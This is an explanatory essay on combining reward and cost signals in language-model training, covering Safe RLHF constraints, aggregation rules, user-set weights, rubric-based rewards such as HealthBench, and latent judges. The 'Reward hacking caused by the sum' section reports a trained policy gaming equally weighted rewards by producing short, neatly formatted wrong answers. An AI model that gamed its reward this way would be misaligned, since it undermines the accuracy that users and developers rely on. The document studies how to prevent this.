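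The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness data train a cost model C, whose score rises with harm. The loss for C has a Bradley–Terry part for the rankings and a second part that pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The cost scale therefore has a meaningful zero, unlike scores learned only from pairwise comparisons.

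Ideally, the policy would maximize helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Nobody can check every possible response, so the researchers limit the average:

maximize the average of R(x, y), subject to: average of C(x, y) ≤ −d

The developer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. Training turns the limit into a penalty, so that at any moment the policy tries to raise the average of

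R(x, y) − λC(x, y)

Here λ is a nonnegative multiplier, not a loading. It rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the average cost is below it.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluators' comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which correspond to winning 89% and 80% of comparisons. Each round also brought new data, so the gains cannot be credited to the limit alone. A more direct test compared the method with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one attribute at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations.

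A limit on the average cost can still allow dangerous responses. Four responses with costs of −3, −3, −3 and 8 average −0.25, so three very safe responses can offset a dangerous one. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replaced the average with a high-confidence guarantee of safety or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

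### Is the penalty a weight?

At each step of training, R − λC is a composite of reward and cost, with weights of 1 and −λ. The developer sets the limit on cost, and that limit determines λ, which *BeaverTails* describes as a coefficient that controls the weighting of cost. Suppose three kinds of risky request are equally common and refusing any of them has a cost of −2. Answering raises the reward and the cost as follows.

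| Request | Reward gained by answering | Cost added by answering | Answering pays if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry homework | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Lock-picking | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Phishing | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

With a limit of −1.5 on the average cost, the best policy answers all the homework questions and a quarter of the lock-picking ones. It mixes answers and refusals on lock-picking only if both are equally good, so λ must be 1.5. If the developer relaxes the limit to −0.5, the policy can answer every lock-picking question and some phishing requests, and λ falls to 0.25. A different mix of requests would change λ even under the same limit.

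The multiplier λ is therefore used as a weight in the score, but it measures how much reward the policy could gain if the limit were one unit looser, not how much harm a unit of helpfulness is worth. Because λ changes during training, scores from different stages are also not comparable. A response with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 scores 0.5 when λ is 1.5 and 1.75 when λ is 0.25.

The penalty does not have to vary during training either. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a developer can calculate the best multiplier in advance and then solve an ordinary optimization problem without a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also proposes a fixed penalty. In theory, then, a fixed penalty with the right value could have matched Dai and colleagues' method. All seven that they tried did worse, perhaps because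 the right value lay between them or because a changing penalty makes training easier.

### How far one attribute can compensate for another

Even with the penalty, a response can make up for harm by being helpful enough. Other aggregation rules restrict this trade-off. Suppose a detailed response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and a balanced response scores 0.5 for both. The last column gives the helpfulness score that a response scoring 0.2 for harmlessness would need to tie with the balanced one.

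| Rule | Detailed (0.9, 0.2) | Balanced (0.5, 0.5) | Helpfulness needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.25, impossible on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.50 | No amount is enough |

The detailed response scores higher under the mean, while the balanced one scores higher under the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and the minimum. Under the mean, a 0.01 gain in helpfulness always offsets a 0.01 loss in harmlessness. Under the geometric mean, offsetting that loss takes more helpfulness when harmlessness is lower: about 0.01 for the balanced response and 0.047 for the detailed one. The minimum depends only on the lower of the two scores.

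Each rule also requires the scales to have certain properties. Adding 1 to every score does not affect the mean's ranking, but it changes the geometric means to 1.51 and 1.50, so the detailed response now ranks higher. The geometric mean therefore requires a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley–Terry scores lack. Doubling every harmlessness score reverses the mean's ranking but not the geometric mean's. The minimum has the strictest requirements, because it compares a helpfulness score directly with a harmlessness score.

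OpenAI used a multiplicative rule to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) scores helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiplies them, which ranks responses in the same order as their geometric mean. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. The paper's definition of helpfulness also reduces the conflict between the two scores, since a refusal that offers safe alternatives can score highly. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, the model trained with the new method gave safer responses to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe on malicious ones. The experiment did not compare multiplication with addition, so it does not show how much the multiplicative rule contributed.

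A stricter option puts safety first. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses such a rule as a baseline. If both responses are harmless, the more helpful one wins. Otherwise, the more harmless one wins. In the example, the balanced response wins if a harmlessness score below 0.3 counts as harmful, but the detailed one wins if the cut-off is 0.1.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 it replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with the geometric mean, as *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010) had proposed. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the aim was to stop treating the components as perfect substitutes. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9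 and 0.3 has an arithmetic mean of 0.70, the same as a country with 0.7 on all three, but its geometric mean is only 0.62. *An Axiomatization of the Human Development Index* (Zambrano, 2011) describes this sensitivity to uneven development as the main conceptual innovation.

Critics objected that the new HDI formula made Africa look much worse than it should. The designers replied, in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, that people should judge an index by the soundness of its principles, not by whether they like its results. Correlations among the three components could not settle this dispute, because it was about how much a long life should make up for a poor education.

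### "Good on every attribute"

Developers who have only Bradley–Terry scores can still limit compensation. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, a different team from those behind HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM, first choose a reference response for each prompt and attribute. For harmlessness this can be a stock refusal. They call a response good on an attribute if an annotator would prefer it to the reference, and they replace its score r with

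u = log σ(r − r_ref)

This is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary offset for each prompt. Adding the transformed scores then multiplies the probabilities:

u₁ + u₂ = log(p₁ × p₂)

If the judgments on the two attributes are independent, p₁ × p₂ is the probability that the response is good on both. In the paper's example, one response is good with a probability of 0.9 on each attribute, and another with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores both sum to 4.39 because the products of their odds are equal (9 × 9 ≈ 0.82 × 99). The transformed sums correspond to p₁ × p₂ values of 0.81 and 0.45, so the first response ranks higher. The transformation also weakens the incentive to raise an already high score. Under the paper's standard settings, raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the policy's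 chance of producing a response by about 10 under the raw score, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one.

Assuming independence can change which response ranks higher. If the scores of the detailed and balanced responses are such probabilities, their chances of being good on both attributes are 0.18 and 0.25 under independence. But the half of annotators who find the balanced response helpful may be the same half who find it harmful. Its chance is then zero, while the detailed response's is at least 0.1. If a halo effect makes the judgments agree as much as possible, the chances are 0.2 and 0.5, the same as under the minimum rule.

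Wang and colleagues compared the method with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores on the Anthropic data. Their method produced more responses that beat the original model's median on both attributes, even when the policy had changed too little for much reward hacking. This criterion favors a method designed to reward doing well on both, but the responses' scores were also visibly more balanced. The method has no explicit weights, though the choice of reference plays a similar role. Lowering the reference for harmlessness makes that attribute easier to satisfy, so training focuses more on helpfulness.

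### When a weighted sum is justified

Decision theorists have studied when people's preferences fit a sum of the form

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* outlines the axioms behind this additive model. With three or more attributes, the central condition is that preferences over some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose a developer prefers a detailed, plainly written recipe to a sketchy, elegant one, but prefers the sketchy version for instructions on making a nerve agent, because the details enable harm. No additive rule can represent both preferences, because the harmlessness term is the same for the two versions and cancels out, so the sum must rank detail against elegance the same way in both cases.

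The developer can sometimes restore independence by redefining the attributes, for example by counting only detail that is safe to give. With only two attributes, the trade-offs between them must also meet a consistency condition.

The independence condition alone does not justify a weighted sum of the raw scores. The geometric mean also satisfies it for positive scores, because its logarithm is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores. To add the raw scores, a developer must also believe that equal steps are equally valuable, so that raising harmlessness from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) notes that some applied papers cite the independence condition but do not mention the assumptions about strength of preference. Those assumptions matter in training because a policy is trained to maximize its average score.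 Under a plain mean, producing the balanced response every time is no better than alternating between a response that scores (1, 0) and one that scores (0, 1).

### Weights set by the user

ArmoRM learns its weights from preferences, but several recent methods let users choose them. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model for each attribute and uses them to guide a frozen language model word by word. For each possible next word, it multiplies the language model's probability by the reward models' probabilities, each raised to a power proportional to the user's weight for that attribute.

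Suppose the language model is equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpfulness model favors "Sure" by 4 to 1, and the harmlessness model favors "Sorry" by 9 to 1. If each model's odds are raised to the power of its weight, the response begins with "Sure" 66% of the time when the user chooses 80% helpfulness and 19% of the time when the user chooses 20%. The user can switch between these settings without retraining. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate reward models with a single one that takes the user's weights as an input.

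These percentages are hard to interpret because the units of the scores are arbitrary. In the example of the senator's address, giving it instead of refusing gains 10.09 points of helpfulness and loses 45.38 points of harmlessness. A weighted sum therefore favors refusing unless the weight on helpfulness exceeds 82%, so a user who asks for 80% helpfulness still gets a refusal. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts the weights into the prompt as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and adds that when the objectives conflict, the model should prefer those with higher weights. Taken literally, this instruction gives strict priority to the objective with the higher weight, so a weight of 51% has the same effect as 99%.

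A weighted sum also cannot give users every compromise they might want. Suppose the detailed and balanced responses are joined by a cautious one that scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. With any weights, either the detailed or the cautious response scores at least 0.55, while the balanced one always scores 0.50. A user who moves a slider across the full range of weights will never see the balanced response, although both the geometric mean and the minimum would rank it first.

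Common evaluations can hide this limitation. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes two measures. Hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that a method's results match or exceed. The mean inner product multiplies each attribute's score by the user's weight and adds the results, so using it assumes that users want a weighted sum. Xie and colleagues report gains of 18.5% in hypervolume and 30.2% in mean inner product on a safety task, but they also use weighted sums to label their training data.

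Letting users set the weights is also harder to justify when the harm falls on someone else. The person who asks for the senator's address can reasonably decide how long or formal the answer should be, but the senator bears the risk if the address is published. A developer could let users weight style and keep harm under a fixed limit, as Safe RLHF does.

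## Weighted rubrics used as rewards

Developers can also list what a good response should contain in a rubric and reward a policy for meeting it. A rubric consists of criteria for one prompt, each with a number of points. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and a formula turns the points into a reward score. The method suits tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that developers also use rubrics alongside automatic checks, because a correct final answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

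### From criteria to a score

In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of how well language models respond in conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 scoring criteria, about ten per conversation. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points.

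Inspect Evals' documentation for its open-source version of *HealthBench* illustrates the scoring with a woman whose doctor wants her to start insulin. She is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 |
| Advises asking the doctor about doses | 4 |
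| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 |

The score is the sum of the points for the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total positive points, here 22. A response that meets the first four criteria and neither of the last two scores 22/22, or 1. If it ignores her fear of needles, it scores 16/22, or 0.73. A response that covers everything but invents a fact scores 14/22, or 0.64, more than the 0.55 for an honest answer that omits needles and doses. In any weighted sum, meeting more criteria can make up for a fabrication. A geometric mean or a minimum would limit this.

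In OpenAI's tests, its model o3 scored 0.60, while physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13. Physicians may have scored lower partly because they write less, since 39% of the criteria concern completeness. The score also depends on which model checks the criteria. OpenAI used GPT-4.1. When Inspect Evals used GPT-4o-mini on 250 of the conversations, o3 scored 0.505, although other settings may have differed too.

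### Training a policy on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this kind of scoring to train a policy. Their reward is

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. Language models wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, working from a reference answer to each. They labeled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). The researchers then gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

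The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It generated 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then raised the probability of responses that scored above the average for their prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without a fixed sum, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Policies trained this way did best overall, with a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over a policy trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric. They found that a fixed sum offers more control but can be brittle. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, they compared several sources of the judge's rating.

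| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric from HealthBench's physicians | 34.8% |

HealthBench is a set of rubrics, so it may favor policies trained on rubrics. But these policies were also up to 7% more accurate on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than policies trained on ratings without a rubric.

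### Why a rubric is formative

A weighted rubric is the clearest formative case among the reward scores considered so far. Whoever writes the rubric chooses the components, the weights and the formula, so the score is exactly a composite, apart from the checker's mistakes. The criteria need not correlate with each other, as with Zhu's checklist for science answers.

Leaving out a criterion has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Without the criterion about needles, the positive points add up to 16, and the response that ignores the patient's fear gets a score of 1 instead of 0.73. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy on the essential criteria alone, its HealthBench score was 34.9%, compared with 37.2% when they used the full rubrics.

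Duplicate criteria also add weight in a composite, as well as reducing error. If the insulin rubric had two criteria about needles, worth 6 points each, needles would account for 43% of the positive points instead of 27%. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes this problem for rubrics with equal weights, where several minor criteria can also outweigh an essential one.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random criteria during training to reduce reward hacking. It also has to handle duplicate criteria. If three criteria state the same requirement and each independently has a 30% chance of removal, the requirement is fully removed only 2.7% of the time. The method therefore groups similar criteria and removes them as a block.

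Most rubrics consist mainly of things to include, so every extra sentence might earn points, while violating one of the few criteria against errors or padding lowers the score only slightly. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a language model to raise the weights of those criteria until a violation lowers the score by at least as much as adding content could raise it. This addresses the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their rubric-trained policy.

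The meaning of a rubric score depends even on the sign of each weight. Gunjal and colleagues asked rubric writers for pitfalls such as "Does not mention…", with negative points. Their training formula is instead designed for positively worded pitfalls, such as "avoids misinformation", and adds 0.9 when a response meets the criterion. Any pitfall used in the formula with its negative wording would have rewarded the omission.

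When the judge gives a single rating after reading the rubric, the components are still explicit but the weights are not. The rating may also depend on things outside the rubric, as the AI judges' verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto seemed to.

### Who sets the weights

HealthBench's physicians know whether advice about insulin is correct, but medical training does not fully settle how many points reassurance should earn compared with advice about doses. That depends partly on what patients need. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model chose the label for each criterion and machine-learning researchers chose the number for each label. Under those numbers, a pitfall counts 90% as much as an essential criterion. The researchers' instructions to the rubric writers set a different scale, with 5 points for essential criteria and −1 or −2 for pitfalls, so a pitfall counts 20% to 40% as much.

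These choices may not have affected the results much. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good pitfalls are hard to generate automatically, because the writer has to anticipate a model's most common or serious mistakes.

OpenAI compared its checker, GPT-4.1, with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments in which physicians decided whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

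Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variance in their judgments. Disagreement was more common when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary context (28.0% of cases) than when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4%). Clearer prompts might therefore remove some of the disagreement, although these types of uncertainty explained only about 3% of its variation.

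The physicians in this check decided only whether a response met each criterion. They did not review the points, so even perfect agreement would not show that the weights are right. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) tests weights more directly, by comparing those in expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. Across the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the average agreement in ranking was only 0.195, where 1 would be perfect. It was negative for 10 of them, meaning the rubric tended to give more points to criteria the panel rated less necessary.

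The panel had only five people, and they may have been wrong where they differed from the experts. But if experts' weights agree this weakly with a panel's priorities, the fact that an expert chose the weights does little to justify them. The developer also has to explain why that expert's priorities should decide what the policy learns.

### Stated weights and actual influence

Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to a factual criterion that 80% of responses meet and a safety criterion that 99% meet. A criterion scored 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that meet it. That gives 0.4 for the factual criterion and about 0.1 for the safety criterion. If the two are uncorrelated, the factual criterion supplies

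0.4² / (0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.17 = 94%

of the variance in the total. Despite the equal weights, differences between responses' scores come almost entirely from the factual criterion.

Correlations also matter. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, give the general formula:

Var(Σ wᵢxᵢ) = Σ wᵢ²Var(xᵢ) + ΣΣ wᵢwⱼCov(xᵢ, xⱼ), for i ≠ j

Standardizing the components makes their variances equal but leaves their correlations unchanged. Suppose correctness and completeness correlate at 0.8, and safety is uncorrelated with both. In an unweighted sum of the three standardized scores, correctness and completeness each share 70% of their variance with the total, while safety shares 22%.

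Beauducel and Kock correct this by multiplying the intended weights W by the inverse of the correlation matrix R. If z stands for the standardized scores, the new composite is proportional to

z R⁻¹ W

In the example, the weights on correctness and completeness fall to 0.56 each, and the weight on safety stays at 1. Each component then shares 47% of its variance with the total. These shares overlap, so they need not add to 100%. To make one component share four times as much variance as another, a developer would set its intended weight to twice the other's, because shared variance is a squared correlation.

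The remedy suits an index that summarizes existing data, such as one for an investment fund, which is the application that Beauducel and Kock propose. In a reward score it can backfire. Suppose a developer wants correctness to share four times as much variance with the score as completeness does, and the two correlate at 0.8. The adjusted weights are then proportional to

2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 for correctness

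1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 for completeness

Completeness still correlates positively with the score, because complete responses tend to be correct. But a policy now loses reward if it makes a response more complete without making it more correct. The correlations also change as the policy learns, so the adjustment would soon be out of date.

As with coherence in HelpSteer2, a small share of variance does not mean a criterion has too little weight. A response that fails the safety criterion still loses all the points for that criterion. Quadrupling its weight would equalize the shares, but it would also deduct as many points for one safety failure as for four factual ones, which the developer may not want.

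In training, a criterion affects what the policy learns only when responses to the same prompt differ on it. With groups of 16 responses per prompt, all the responses meet the safety criterion in about 85% of groups, so the criterion has no effect in those groups. The same happens with the factual criterion in about 3% of groups.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) standardizes each criterion's scores across responses before applying the weights, and ignores criteria that hardly vary. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) calculates weights from the covariances between criteria. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses and less to those that duplicate others. Because such weights do not show how important a criterion is, it combines them with importance weights set in advance.

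### Reward hacking caused by the sum

Adding rewards with fixed weights can misdirect training even when every reward is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format and staying within a length limit. Simple rules, rather than a rubric, determined these rewards, but the arithmetic is the same.

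Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the reward for accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Such an answer scores 0 for accuracy and 1 each for length and format, for a total of 2, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted scores 1. In a group with seven of these wrong answers and one such correct answer, GRPO makes the correct answer less likely. Once all the answers in a group are short, neatly formatted and wrong, their scores are equal, so the group gives no training signal toward accuracy.

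The proposed correction, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), updates the weights during training. It raises the weight of a reward whose average is below the others', whose values vary a lot, or which has stopped improving. The part of the formula for low averages is

Sᵢ = log(1 + e^(5(m − mᵢ)))

where mᵢ is the average of reward i and m is the mean of all the averages. AMRP multiplies Sᵢ by similar factors for variability and lack of progress, then rescales the results so that the weights average 1. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 and the other two rewards average 0.9. Using Sᵢ alone, accuracy gets a weight of 2.45 and the others get 0.27 each. A short wrong answer now scores 0.55, and a correct but untidy one scores 2.45.

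The table gives average results on three mathematics tests. For DRBO, an earlier method, it shows the version that favors whichever rewards have recently improved most.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

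Training with fixed weights made the model much less accurate than before, while AMRP made it more accurate. Yet AMRP scores lower than both of the other methods on the equally weighted mean. Preferring AMRP means judging the results by a different composite, in which accuracy counts for more. On the formative reading, the original fault was therefore in the equal weights, which did not match what the researchers wanted.

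Better fixed weights might have been enough. Yuan, Fan and colleagues tried weights of 1.5 for accuracy, 0.75 for format and 0.75 for length, which raised accuracy only to 45.9. But with those weights, a wrong answer that is short and well formatted still ties with a correct answer that is neither, at 1.5 each. A correct answer always scores higher only if accuracy has more weight than format and length combined, and they did not report testing such weights.

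The collapse also depended on the algorithm and the model. With PPO instead of GRPO, fixed equal weights left accuracy at 54.3, only slightly below the untrained model's, and AMRP raised it to 57.8. The accuracy of a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, rose from 8.5 to 15.9 even with fixed weights and GRPO, and to 18.6 with AMRP.

In another experiment, the rewards were ArmoRM's ratings of helpfulness, correctness and coherence. AMRP improved the average rating by only about half a point out of 100, from 78.9 to 79.5 with the Qwen model. The researchers explain that these ratings are highly correlated, which leaves little imbalance to correct. ArmoRM supplied both the rewards and the final ratings, so the test cannot show whether the responses improved in ways ArmoRM does not measure.

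Adaptive weights no longer express fixed priorities. A criterion may lag because it is hard, so an unimportant one that the policy cannot meet could keep a high weight throughout training. AMRP can multiply its weights by fixed priorities to counter this. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead groups criteria by severity, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication", and adjusts the weights by group, limiting the changes so that they do not alter the rubric's priorities.

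### Judging without a written assessment

Checking a rubric criterion by criterion takes time because the judge usually writes out its assessment. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LatentGRM, which skips this writing. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and two responses, then carries out the intermediate steps as a short series of vectors inside the network before giving its verdict. Each vector is a weighted mixture of word representations. "Latent" here refers to these hidden steps, not to a latent variable that causes the verdict.

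To train LatentGRM, the researchers compressed written assessments into vectors and taught the judge to produce the vectors itself. With eight billion parameters and a majority vote over five attempts, LatentGRM picked the better response in 69.0% of pairs, averaged over eight tests. A judge with the same base model and training data that wrote out its assessments did so in 68.1%. On four of the tests, LatentGRM needed about a ninth as many steps and was 6 to 7 times faster.

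The rubric still affected the verdicts. The researchers changed one criterion so that it favored a particular response, for example by asking for rich detail instead of brevity. On average, this raised the log odds of choosing that response by 4.58, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 99%. Rewording the criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect. When the researchers gave the judge the original rubric but the vectors it had produced under the changed one, the log odds rose by 2.75, so the vectors carry information about the criteria.

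A third judge also saw the rubric but learned to give only a verdict. Comparing it with the other two suggests that neither kind of intermediate step is always necessary.

| Judge, with five votes | RewardBench Chat | RewardBench Chat Hard | RewardBench 2 Precise IF | RewardBench 2 Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 91.6% | 67.4% | 41.6% | 86.6% |
| Written assessment | 91.8% | 70.5% | 45.0% | 81.1% |
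| LatentGRM | 89.9% | 73.0% | 43.4% | 87.5% |

All three judges received explicit criteria, so their similar accuracy shows only that a judge doesn't need to write out an assessment of each criterion. Testing whether a judge needs the criteria would require a fourth judge with the same training but no rubric. The closest evidence is from Gunjal and colleagues, who trained policies with four judges, each with and without a rubric. The rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with the smallest judge but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with another, so its value may depend heavily on the judge.

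Explicit components would still be needed even if accuracy were high. These tests measure agreement with existing preferences, and the training data kept only the generated rubrics that led to the preferred verdict. But a developer may want a rubric precisely to depart from annotators' choices.

Explicit components also let people inspect a score. Yuan, Liang and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the vectors back into text, and it recovered every "met", "partly met" and "not met" label in 94% of assessments. However, they tested it on vectors made by compressing written assessments, not on vectors the judge produces by itself. Explicit weights are also easier to adjust. A developer who wants safety to count three times as much as style can change one number in a weighted sum. LatentGRM doesn't add up points to reach its verdict, so the developer would have to reword the rubric and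 measure how much the verdicts change.
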